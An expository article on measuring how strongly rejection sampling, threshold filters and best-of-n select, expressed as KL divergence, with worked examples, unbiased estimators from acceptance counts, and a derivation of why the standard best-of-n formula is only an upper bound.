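# Measuring the selection strength of best-of-n and rejection sampling as KL divergence

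## What it means to measure how hard a filter selects

In language-model training, rejection sampling means sampling many outputs from a model, checking or scoring them, discarding the worse ones and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods for tuning models to human preferences. The selection can be mild (dropping a few garbled answers) or severe (keeping one answer in a thousand). The usual measure of its strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of outputs that pass the filter and the model's unfiltered distribution.

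Suppose a model answers a maths problem 100 times and gets it right 25 times. A script deletes the 75 wrong answers, and the developers train the model on the 25 correct ones. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a loop of this kind for maths and code: sample many solutions from the current model, weight them by reward, fine-tune, and repeat. If the developers trained on all 100 answers, the model would be imitating itself and, apart from sampling noise, wouldn't change. Training on only the 25 correct answers does change it, even though the model wrote every example and the training procedure is still imitation. Measuring how hard the filter selects means measuring how far it moves the model from plain imitation of its own outputs.

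### The terms, and a calculation by hand

A *filter* is any rule that keeps some sampled outputs and discards the rest. The *base policy* is the model that produces those outputs, together with its sampling temperature ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for anything that turns inputs into outputs). The outputs the filter keeps follow the *target distribution*, and the model trained on them is the *student*.

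The *density ratio* of an output is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base policy. If the base policy writes a particular correct solution 2% of the time, that solution makes up 8% of what the filter keeps, so its density ratio is 4. Every other correct solution has the same ratio, and every wrong one has a ratio of 0. The *maximum ratio* is the largest density ratio over all outputs. Here it is 4, so selection can multiply an output's probability by at most 4.

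The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over outputs of the new distribution:

KL(new‖base) = Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / base(y) )

If the probability of a correct answer to the maths problem is exactly 25%, we can calculate the sum over just two outcomes, correct and incorrect. Grouping the answers this way doesn't change the result, because the density ratio is the same for all answers within each group. The new distribution puts probability 1 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", so the incorrect answers contribute nothing and the sum is 1 × log(1/0.25) = log 4, or about 1.39.

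A less strict script might instead pass every correct answer and a random third of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would keep 25 correct and 25 incorrect.

| | Base policy | Strict filter | Density ratio | Sloppy filter | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence | | 1.39 | | 0.14 | |

The sloppy filter's KL is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log(0.67), about 0.14. Its maximum ratio is half that of the strict filter, but its KL is only about a tenth as large. This is because the KL is an average, while the maximum ratio is a worst case, and the wrong answers, which are rarer after filtering, lower the average.

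These figures are in *nats*, the unit used with the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The strict filter comes to exactly 2 bits, because keeping a quarter of the answers means halving them twice. The sloppy one comes to 0.21 bits.

The maximum ratio also links these filters to rejection sampling in the older, statistical sense. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a procedure that draws from a distribution p to obtain samples from another distribution q. It requires a number M that the ratio q/p never exceeds, and it accepts each draw with probability q/(Mp). With M = 4 and the strict filter's ratios, it accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. With M = 2 and the sloppy filter's ratios, it accepts every correct answer and a third of the wrong ones. The same paper notes that much of the literature uses "rejection sampling" to mean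 *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, and which can differ from the statistical procedure.

### Why the new distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. If the base policy comes first, the calculation for the strict filter includes the term 0.75 × log(0.75/0), which is infinite. The divergence would be infinite for any filter that entirely rules out something the base policy can produce, whether it removed one answer in a million or all but one. If the new distribution comes first, the result is finite because the filter keeps only answers the base policy can produce.

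This order also averages over the right outputs, the ones the student will train on. Suppose somebody picks one of the kept answers and asks whether it came from the filtered or the raw supply. A correct answer is four times as likely under the filtered supply as under the raw one, so the weight of evidence for the filtered supply is log 4. KL(new‖base) is the average weight of evidence per kept output.

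*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) restates a known result that gives another reason. Among all distributions that always answer correctly, the filtered one is closest to the base model, as measured by KL in this direction. If 20 of the 25 correct answers use algebra and 5 use a diagram, the filter keeps that four-to-one mix, and its KL is 1.39 nats. A rule that kept only the algebra answers would also always be correct, but its KL would be log(1/0.20), or 1.61 nats. For a rule that kept only the diagram answers, it would be 3.00 nats. So 1.39 nats is the smallest KL possible for a distribution that is always correct on this problem, and anything above it reflects a preference among correct answers.

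### KL as an amount of optimization

Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao proposed treating this quantity as a measure of effort in *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), a post published by OpenAI. They examined what happens when developers optimize a proxy for what they actually want, such as a *reward model* (a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer). They plotted the damage against the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original one, which in their words "measures how much optimization we have done". Their simplest example is a general form of the strict filter, which keeps sampling until an output lands in some chosen subset. The KL divergence is then the negative log of the probability that a single sample lands in that subset.

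Using KL this way is more a convention than a discovery, and researchers were already doing it informally. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that KL from their supervised baseline can serve as a distance. Later, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used KL as its "degree of optimization" for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Much of the appeal of KL is that it applies to both methods. Reinforcement learning doesn't produce a model by keeping some samples and discarding the rest, so there is no fraction kept to report, but the trained model does have a KL from the model it started as.

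For best-of-n, the post gives the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved to be only an upper bound. Hilton and Gao report that in the settings they had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats. By comparison, 1.39 nats is weak selection, though Hilton and Gao caution that "not all nats are equal".

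Three methods recur below. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the loop with the improved model. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) sampled translations from a model, kept those that a reward model scored above a cut-off, and fine-tuned the model on them in several passes with a rising cut-off. Best-of-n distillation teaches a model to produce in one attempt the kind of output that best-of-n would have picked from n samples. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a training algorithm.

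### Who needs the number

Measuring how hard a filter selects is useful to someone who trusts imitation of a known source. The base policy may have learned from human-written solutions and behave much as their writers did, or it may have been in use for a year, so that its faults are familiar. In either case, the trust rests largely on knowing that each kind of bad output occurs only so often. Filtering the outputs and training on the rest introduces a form of optimization, which imitation was supposed to avoid, even if the filter looks harmless. Anyone relying on the policy then needs to know how much of the original trust still applies.

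The maximum ratio limits how much more common any kind of output can become in the target distribution. Suppose one solution in a thousand passes the script by exploiting a bug in it instead of solving the problem. Among the kept answers, these solutions make up four in a thousand. Their share can't grow by more than this factor of four, and the same limit applies to every other kind of output, including kinds that nobody thought to look for. Best-of-n has a similar limit. The formula that Sessa and colleagues derive for its distribution multiplies each output's base probability by one factor that is at most 1 and another that is at most n, so no output becomes more than n times as likely.

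If the maximum ratio is 4, no output becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the base policy, so someone who was comfortable with the base policy probably still can be, unless the safety margin was already thin. If a filter keeps one output in a thousand, a one-in-a-million failure can become a one-in-a-thousand failure, and the base policy's good record is much weaker evidence that the filtered outputs are safe. KL is a looser guide to this risk because it is an average, so it can stay small even when some rare output becomes much more likely. But KL is the number people usually report, and the one that allows comparison with reinforcement learning.

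The measurement is also useful to anyone who relies on a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues penalized KL from their supervised model during reinforcement learning, partly to keep the policy from drifting towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores might be unreliable.

### Four things to fix before measuring

A KL figure means little unless the reader knows the base policy (including its temperature), the prompts, the filtering rule, and whether the figure describes the target distribution or the student.

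Temperature, the setting people most easily forget, sharpens or flattens the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word). At 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, below 1 the likely tokens become likelier, and at 0 it always takes the top one. Stiennon and colleagues drew the candidates for their best-of-N policies from the supervised baseline at temperature 0.7, then used the formula to compute the KL from that baseline, which they listed as 1.2 nats for best-of-8 and 3.2 for best-of-64. The formula depends only on n and compares the winner with the sampler that supplied the candidates. Those figures are therefore relative to the baseline at 0.7, not to the same network at temperature 1, or at temperature 0, which the team used for all models in the final human evaluations.

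The gap need not be small. Suppose, as a toy example, that every token in a summary is a choice between two options to which the model assigns probabilities of 75% and 25%. Temperature 0.7 shifts these to about 83% and 17%, a divergence of 0.017 nats from temperature 1. Over a 40-token summary, this adds up to 0.7 nats before any selection, more than half the figure for best-of-8. Real tokens have many possible values and their probabilities vary, so the true amount could be larger or smaller. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range of temperatures for rejection sampling, so the question applies to most published work.

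KL is defined separately for each prompt, so the overall figure depends on which prompts are used. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes this explicit by defining the divergence between two policies as an average over a stated distribution of prompts. The strict filter's KL is 1.39 nats on a problem the model solves 25% of the time, 0.11 nats on one it solves 90% of the time, and 4.61 nats on one it solves 1% of the time. Someone could therefore lower the average by adding easy problems.

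"We kept the best quarter" is also ambiguous about the filtering rule. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored outputs for each. Keeping the best output for each prompt leaves five of the twenty. Keeping the five highest-scoring outputs overall also leaves five, but two of those belong to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule changes the mix of prompts as well as the answers in the student's training data.

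The remaining choice is whether to measure the target distribution or the student. Plain best-of-n has no student, since the selection happens at each query and the model's weights don't change. A student trained towards the target distribution may fall short of it, or may memorize the 25 solutions and overshoot. The result also depends on the training objective. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on filtered samples pushes the student to cover everything in the target distribution, at the risk of leaving some probability on bad outputs, while the usual reinforcement-learning objective tends to concentrate probability on a few high-probability answers. Sessa and colleagues saw a difference of this kind on a summarization task when they trained students towards the same best-of-8 distribution with different objectives. The student trained with the covering objective alone got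 lower reward than the others.

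## Threshold and pass/fail filters: computing KL from the acceptance rate

For a given base policy and prompt, the KL divergence of a pass/fail filter depends only on its *acceptance rate* α, the probability that it keeps an output drawn from the base policy. The strict filter's 1.39 nats came from log(1/0.25), and the same formula, log(1/α), works for any filter that keeps every output in some set and nothing outside it. Examples include a correct/incorrect check and a *threshold filter*, which keeps every output scoring at or above a cut-off.

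### Filters that keep a fixed set of outputs

Suppose the base policy lands in the set S with probability α. Before filtering, the outputs in S share a total probability of α. After filtering they share a total of 1. The filter has no preference among them, so each one's probability grows by the same factor:

new(y) = base(y) / α for y in S, and 0 otherwise

The density ratio is therefore 1/α for every kept output, which makes the maximum ratio 1/α too. The KL averages the log of that ratio over the kept outputs, and the average of a constant is the constant:

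KL(new‖base) = Σ new(y) · log(1/α) = log(1/α)

| Acceptance rate α | Maximum ratio | KL (nats) | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.105 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.693 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.386 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.303 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.605 | 99.5% |

The win rate is the probability that a kept output scores higher than a fresh output from the base policy, with ties counting as half a win. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives it as 1 − α/2. The fresh output misses the cut-off with probability 1 − α, and then it loses. Otherwise both are random draws from the outputs that pass, so each is equally likely to win. Tightening a filter from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 doubles the KL but raises the win rate by only 4.5 percentage points.

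The KL depends on a filter only through its acceptance rate α, so a classifier's threshold alone does not determine it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The first filter kept 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, if they contained the string "amazing". The second kept stories with a negative opening if an emotion classifier gave their last sentence a "joy" probability above 0.98. The acceptance rates, estimated from about a million samples, were 0.0023 and 0.005, which correspond to 6.07 and 5.30 nats. The string match therefore selects harder than the classifier filter, despite the classifier's high threshold.

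Kim and colleagues also prove an identity that makes sense of the algebra example above. If a distribution p only ever produces outputs that pass the filter, then

KL(p‖base) = KL(p‖new) + log(1/α)

Of the algebra-only rule's 1.61 nats, 1.39 come from requiring a correct answer. The other 0.22 come from also requiring algebra, which 80% of the correct answers use (log(1/0.8) = 0.22).

### Filters that keep an output only some of the time

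A language model acting as a judge may pass an answer on one run and fail the same answer on the next. To cover such cases, let a(y) be the probability that the filter keeps output y once the base policy has produced it. The derivation hardly changes:

α = Σ base(y) · a(y)

new(y) = base(y) · a(y) / α

KL(new‖base) = log(1/α) + Σ new(y) · log a(y)

The last term is the average of log a(y) over the kept outputs. Because a(y) is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so this term is never positive and log(1/α) is an upper bound on the KL. The bound equals the KL only when every a(y) is 0 or 1, which is the case where the filter accepts a fixed set of outputs.

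The base policy solves the maths problem 25% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge keeps 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 of all answers, so log(1/α) is 1.20 nats. Of the kept answers, 75% are correct, so the average of log a(y) over them is 0.75 × log 0.9 + 0.25 × log 0.1, or −0.65. The KL is therefore 1.20 − 0.65 = 0.55 nats, less than half of what the acceptance rate alone would suggest.

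The gap can equal the whole bound. If a script deletes each answer with probability 0.5, α is 0.5 and the bound is 0.69 nats, but the distribution of answers stays the same, so the KL is zero. Multiplying every a(y) by the same constant below 1 lowers the acceptance rate without changing the KL. A tighter bound, unaffected by such constants, is the log of the maximum ratio, which equals the largest a(y) divided by α. For the judge, this is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10 nats.

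Removing duplicates is a more realistic example. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model (one that generates by removing noise step by step) to propose molecules, and wanted to fine-tune it on the stable ones without losing variety. Their filter rejects unstable molecules and keeps one copy of each stable structure, so each of N copies survives with probability 1/N. Whether an output survives therefore depends on the rest of the batch. They prove that the kept samples still follow the base distribution multiplied by the expected acceptance probability, so the identity holds if a(y) is y's average chance of survival over the batches it might appear in. The same is true of best-of-n, which has an acceptance rate of 1/n and a KL below log n.

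Suppose that, among the 100 maths answers, the 20 correct algebra answers are identical to each other, as are the 5 correct diagram answers, and the script keeps one of each. For simplicity, suppose also that every batch has these exact counts. The acceptance rate falls to 0.02, which gives a bound of 3.91 nats. The kept data is half algebra and half diagram, so the average of log a(y) is 0.5 × log(1/20) + 0.5 × log(1/5), or −2.30. Adding this to the bound gives a KL of 1.61 nats, only slightly more than the KL from the correctness check alone.

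The maximum ratio changes more. Diagram answers rise from 5% of the base policy's output to 50% of the kept data, a factor of 10, whereas the correctness check alone allowed a factor of at most 4. Removing duplicates favours rare answers, so anyone relying on the base policy's record should count it as part of the filter.

### Rejection sampling towards a chosen target

So far the filter came first and the target distribution followed from it. Classical rejection sampling works in the opposite direction: the user chooses the target q first. With M as the bound on q(y)/base(y), the acceptance rule given earlier becomes

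a(y) = q(y) / (M · base(y))

The acceptance rate is Σ base(y) · a(y) = Σ q(y)/M = 1/M. Dividing base(y) · a(y) by this rate gives q(y), so the kept outputs follow the target exactly. In the KL identity, the first term is log M and the second contains −log M, so M cancels, leaving the average of log(q(y)/base(y)). The KL therefore depends only on the target, even though the acceptance rate depends on the user's choice of M. Doubling M to be safe doubles the average number of samples drawn per kept output without changing the distribution of kept outputs.

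The noisy judge, for example, turns a base policy that is 25% correct into a distribution that is 75% correct, so correct answers have a density ratio of 3. Rejection sampling with M = 3 reaches the same distribution by accepting every correct answer and one in nine wrong answers, which is a third of all samples. The judge accepts 30%, which corresponds to M = 3.33.

In language-model training, the target often comes from a reward model. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) aims for a distribution in which each output's base probability is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. Here r(y) is the reward, and a smaller β means stronger selection. The filter accepts an output with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Substituting this into the identity gives

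KL(new‖base) = log(1/α) − (r_max − average reward of the kept outputs) / β

When β is very large, the filter accepts everything and the KL is zero. When β is small, the acceptance rate α can be very low. In an example from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, β is 0.1 and a typical sample falls 1 point short of the best possible reward, so α is about e^−10, or roughly 0.00004. Then log(1/α) is 10 nats, but the KL is lower unless every kept output has the maximum reward. If the kept outputs fall 0.2 short of the maximum on average, the KL is 10 − 0.2/0.1 = 8 nats.

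That paper's solution is to move through a series of intermediate targets with gradually falling β, filtering samples from each target to reach the next. With 11 steps, each can accept about 40% of its samples. The 11 rates still multiply to e^−10, so the final selection is just as strong. The steps make this selection practical, provided there is a way to sample from each intermediate distribution.

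*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* estimates the acceptance probabilities from 64 responses sampled from the base policy, so the fraction of responses it keeps only approximates the α in the formula.

### Estimating the KL by sampling until the first success

Developers rarely know α exactly and have to estimate it. One way to run a filter is to keep sampling until an output passes, return that output and stop. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* calls this *rewind-and-repeat*. A particular passing output y can arrive on the first try, on the second after one failure, and so on, which gives it a total probability of

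base(y) · (1 + (1−α) + (1−α)² + …) = base(y) / α

This is the plain filter's target distribution, so the KL is again log(1/α). Returning one text takes 1/α tries on average, or about 435 with the "amazing" filter.

The number of tries also provides an estimate of the KL. Let M be the try on which the first success occurs (no longer the bound in rejection sampling), and let H(n) be the *harmonic number* 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H(0) = 0. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that H(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of log(1/α), meaning that its expected value is exactly log(1/α). At α = 0.25, a quarter of runs succeed on the first try and give an estimate of 0. Success on the second try gives 1, on the third 1.5 and on the fourth 1.83. The expected value is log 4 ≈ 1.39, although no single run gives that estimate.

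The proof is short, and the version here follows *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020), which adapts a 1959 theorem by de Groot. It starts from the standard series for the logarithm:

log(1/α) = (1−α) + (1−α)²/2 + (1−α)³/3 + …

The term 1/k appears in H(M−1) only if M is greater than k, which means the first k tries all fail. This happens with probability (1−α)^k, so 1/k contributes (1−α)^k/k on average, and summing over all k gives the series. The same paper shows that no other function of M is unbiased for every α, because a function has only one power series in 1−α.

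The estimate from a single run is noisy. A similar calculation shows that its variance is Σ (1−α)^k/k², which can't exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, however rare success is. Averaging 100 runs therefore brings the standard error down to 0.13 nats or less. When success is rarer, the estimate takes more samples but doesn't get much noisier. 100 runs take about 400 samples at α = 0.25 and about 10,000 at α = 0.01.

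Sampling can also continue past the first success. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) shows that if sampling stops at the r-th success, on try N, then H(N−1) − H(r−1) is an unbiased estimate of log(1/α). If the 25th correct answer arrives on the 100th try, the estimate is 1.40 nats. The estimator is unbiased only if the number of successes was fixed in advance and the number of tries was left open.

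### Estimating it from a fixed number of samples

Most pipelines draw a fixed number K of outputs per prompt and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate of the KL is log(K/c), which is 1.39 nats for 25 correct answers out of 100. This estimate is infinite when c = 0. Unless α is 1, there is always some chance of that, so the estimate's expected value is infinite too, even on easy prompts where c = 0 is very unlikely. Dropping the cases where c = 0 makes the expected value finite, but it also removes the cases that point to strong selection.

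No estimate based on a fixed K can be unbiased for every α, because the expected value of any finite function of c is a polynomial in α. A polynomial stays bounded as α approaches zero, while log(1/α) grows without limit. H(K) − H(c) instead estimates the first K terms of the series, which is as many as the samples allow.

To see why, add one more sample. H(K) − H(c) rises by 1/(K+1), and if the new sample passes, it also falls by 1/(c+1). The new sample passes with probability α regardless of the others, so the expected change is

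1/(K+1) − α · E[1/(c+1)]

where E means the average over possible values of c. Writing out the binomial probabilities of c and using C(K,c)/(c+1) = C(K+1,c+1)/(K+1), where C(K,c) is the number of ways to choose c items from K, gives

E[1/(c+1)] = (1 − (1−α)^(K+1)) / ((K+1) · α)

The numerator is the chance of at least one success in K+1 tries. Substituting this gives an expected change of (1−α)^(K+1)/(K+1), the next term of the series. The estimate is zero with no samples, and each sample adds one term on average.

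We can check this by hand for K = 2. No successes gives H(2) = 1.5, one success gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and two give 0. Their probability-weighted average is 1.5 · (1−α)² + 0.5 · 2α(1−α), which simplifies to (1−α) + (1−α)²/2, the first two terms of the series.

On ordinary prompts the two estimates barely differ. For 25 successes out of 100, H(100) − H(25) is 1.37 nats against 1.39. For one success they are 4.19 and 4.61. For none, H(100) is 5.19, and no result from 100 samples can give a higher figure. The missing terms, from (1−α)^(K+1)/(K+1) onwards, all have the same sign, so on average the estimate is too low. With K = 100 the shortfall looks like this:

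| True α | log(1/α) | Average of H(100) − H(c) | Shortfall | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | under 0.01 | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.39 | 0.22 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.09 | 1.82 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 5.18 | 4.03 | 99% |

The estimate is good when K is several times larger than 1/α. When K is well below 1/α, the estimate mostly reflects the number of samples, and prompts with very different acceptance rates get nearly the same score. The same limit appears in reinforcement learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the log of the pass rate in the same series and notes that the later terms capture the rare successes, which matter most on hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term. The method built on this expansion estimates a gradient from N sampled answers, and *RL2ML* (2026) states that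 this estimate is unbiased for the series cut off at N terms.

If all 100 samples fail, it is more accurate to report a lower bound on the KL. An acceptance rate above 3% would produce 100 straight failures less than 5% of the time, so the result supports a KL of at least 3.5 nats. This assumes the base policy can sometimes produce a sample that passes, which may not be true for that prompt. Either way, the prompt contributes no training examples in that batch, which matters when averaging over prompts.

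### When the acceptance rate is the better measure

Computing a KL from density ratios usually requires the probability of each sampled output under two distributions. For a pass/fail filter, the KL can be computed from the acceptance rate, which requires only the number of outputs sampled and the number kept. So the base policy could be a model behind an interface that returns only text, or a chain of models and search tools whose overall output probabilities nobody can compute.

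Anil and colleagues rely on this advantage. A diffusion model gives the probability of each denoising step but not of the finished image or molecule, so the KL between two such models' final outputs is intractable. Developers sometimes penalize the KL over the whole sequence of steps instead, but that is only an upper bound on the KL between final outputs. Filtering finished samples and training on the ones that pass avoids the problem, because it doesn't require the probability of any sample.

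The same two counts also give an upper bound of 1/α on the maximum ratio, even for a soft filter. If a developer kept 5% of the samples, no kind of output is more than 20 times as common in the kept data as in the original samples.

The acceptance rate has to account for every discard that depends on the output. Suppose a pipeline deletes answers that hit a length limit, then checks the rest and passes half of them. If the length limit removed 40% of the answers, the acceptance rate is 0.3, not 0.5, and the KL is 1.20 nats instead of 0.69. Deleting long answers is selection even if its only purpose was to save memory. Random subsampling should be left out, because it lowers the acceptance rate without changing the distribution the student learns to imitate.

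## Best-of-n: the log n − (n−1)/n formula and why it is an upper bound

The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n, is up to one nat below the limit of log n set by the acceptance rate. The formula is exact if two draws never get the same score. Draws tie when the model writes the same answer twice or when the scorer uses only a few distinct scores. Ties make the true KL lower than the formula's value, sometimes by several nats.

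### The formula when scores never tie

The *score quantile* F of an output is the probability that a new output sampled from the base policy scores no higher. An output with F = 0.9 scores above 90% of the base policy's outputs. F depends only on how outputs rank, not on the reward model's scale. For an output sampled from the base policy, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

An output wins if the other n−1 draws all score lower. The draws are independent, so its chance of selection is

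a(y) = F^(n−1)

Dividing a(y) by the acceptance rate of 1/n gives the density ratio:

new(y) / base(y) = n · F^(n−1)

With n = 4, the highest-scoring outputs become 4 times as likely, outputs at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and outputs at the median half as likely. Only outputs above the 63rd percentile become more likely. With n = 64, that threshold rises to the 94th percentile.

The KL identity for filters that keep an output only some of the time now gives

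KL(new‖base) = log n + (n−1) · (average of log F over the winners)

The winner's F is the largest of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log F is therefore

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = −1/n

and the KL is log n − (n−1)/n.

The first term, log n, is the KL of a threshold filter that keeps the top 1/n of outputs. The second term is subtracted because best-of-n selects less consistently than a threshold. With n = 64, an output at the 95th percentile beats its 63 rivals about 4% of the time, whereas a threshold at the top 1/64 would never keep it. The subtracted term, (n−1)/n, is the average of −log a(y) over the winners, where a(y) is the probability that y beats its n−1 rivals. It approaches 1 as n grows and never exceeds it.

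The ratio n·F^(n−1) has the same form as the reward-weighted targets in the previous section, with (n−1)·log F in place of r(y)/β, so best-of-n reaches its average log F at the smallest possible KL. It does the same for average reward only in a special case, which *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out. The reward must have a maximum, and the share of outputs below a given reward must fall exponentially with the distance from that maximum. There is no particular reason for a real reward model to behave this way.

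### The threshold filter with the same KL

A threshold filter that accepts a fraction α of samples has a KL of log(1/α). It selects as hard as best-of-n when this equals log n − (n−1)/n, which gives α = e^((n−1)/n)/n, or about e/n when n is large.

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Threshold filter with the same KL keeps | Maximum ratio of that threshold filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 82% | 1.2 |
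| 4 | 0.636 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 4.2% | 24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |

Best-of-64 discards 98.4% of its samples, but measured by KL divergence, it selects only about as hard as keeping the top 4.2% of outputs. Best-of-2 discards half of its samples and selects no harder than a filter that drops the worst 18%. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats to the formula's value.

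Two filters with the same KL can have different maximum ratios. For best-of-n the maximum ratio is n, which is up to e ≈ 2.7 times that of the threshold filter with the same KL. For example, best-of-64 can make a rare kind of output up to 64 times as common, while the matching threshold filter can make it up to 24 times as common.

### From an equality to an upper bound

For several years researchers used the formula as if it were always exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* lists six works that did so, starting with Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and including OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* and a 2023 study of reward-model overoptimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The derivation in the OpenAI post depends on the unstated assumption that the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws.

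The formula can overstate the KL even when a model has only two possible outputs. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The KL is log 2 minus the entropy of the best-of-n output, so it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats.

| n | Formula | True KL for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
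| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 |

By the tenth draw a 1 has almost certainly appeared, so further draws change almost nothing. The formula's value keeps growing because it is based on the assumption that a better output can always be found. The ties come from drawing the same output more than once, since the scorer gives the two outputs different scores.

The main theorem of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* is that the formula is an upper bound for every n and every prompt, and therefore also for the average over any set of prompts. So the older papers may have overstated, but not understated, how far best-of-n moved from the base policy. Where they reported that best-of-n did well for its KL, the true trade-off is at least as good. The formula is also still valid as a limit on drift. But it can mislead in comparisons of selection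 strength, because a reinforcement-learning run at 3.2 nats, the formula's value for best-of-64, may have moved much further from its starting point than best-of-64 did on the same prompts.

The paper also extends the bound to *blockwise* best-of-n, which draws n candidates for the next block of tokens, keeps the best one and continues from there. The KL is at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks, so a small n can still amount to strong selection when it is applied many times within one output. For example, picking the best of 4 candidates for each 32-token block of a 256-token answer gives 8 blocks and a limit of 5.1 nats, about the same as the limit for picking the best of 440 complete answers. The maximum ratio also multiplies from block to block, up to 4^8, or 65,536.

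### Why ties lower the KL

We can line up all possible outputs between 0 and 1, from lowest to highest score, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. Drawing from the base policy means picking a random point and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-n means picking n random points and returning the output at the rightmost one.

The rightmost point has density n·v^(n−1), so its KL from a single random point is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. But the system returns only the output, and the position of the point within the segment is lost. An output whose segment runs from a to b has a best-of-n probability of b^n − a^n and a density ratio of

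(b^n − a^n) / (b − a)

which is the average of n·v^(n−1) over the segment. The formula counts the differences in density inside each segment as selection, although every point there stands for the same output. The true KL equals the formula minus the average KL within the winning segments.

For the coin with n = 2, the within-segment KL is 0.193 nats for output 0, which is selected a quarter of the time, and 0.019 nats for output 1, which is selected the rest of the time. Their weighted average is 0.062 nats. Subtracting this from the formula's 0.193 gives the true KL of 0.131 nats.

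Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached the same bound by a more general route. His proof uses the *data-processing inequality*: if samples from two distributions go through the same procedure, the KL between the results can't be larger than the KL between the originals. The procedure may itself be random. The proof has three steps:

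1. Draw n random numbers from an exponential distribution. The KL between the largest of them and a single draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n.
2. Convert each number into a score with a function that never reverses their order. The largest number becomes the largest score, so this step turns the first pair of distributions into the best-of-n scores and the base policy's scores. The KL can't rise.
3. Convert each score into an output that has that score. Again the KL can't rise.

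The proof in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* assumes a finite number of outputs, each with a different score. Mroueh allows infinitely many outputs and lets different outputs share a score, but he requires that the same random procedure can turn scores back into outputs for both the base policy and best-of-n. Breaking ties at random meets this requirement because outputs that share a score then keep the same relative probabilities as under the base policy.

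The formula is exact if neither conversion loses information. Mroueh's conditions are that each output has its own score, there are infinitely many possible outputs, and the score distribution is continuous with no gaps. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so for text the formula is always slightly too high, though often by far too little to notice.

The data-processing inequality also implies that, for a fixed n, making a scorer less detailed cannot raise the KL. Suppose a judge rates 50% of outputs bad, 30% acceptable and 20% good. Best-of-4 then returns a bad output 6% of the time, an acceptable one 35% of the time and a good one 59% of the time, for a KL of 0.560 nats. If the judge stops separating acceptable from good, best-of-4 can no longer favor good outputs over acceptable ones, and the KL drops to 0.459. If the judge instead gives every output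 its own score, the KL rises to nearly 0.636.

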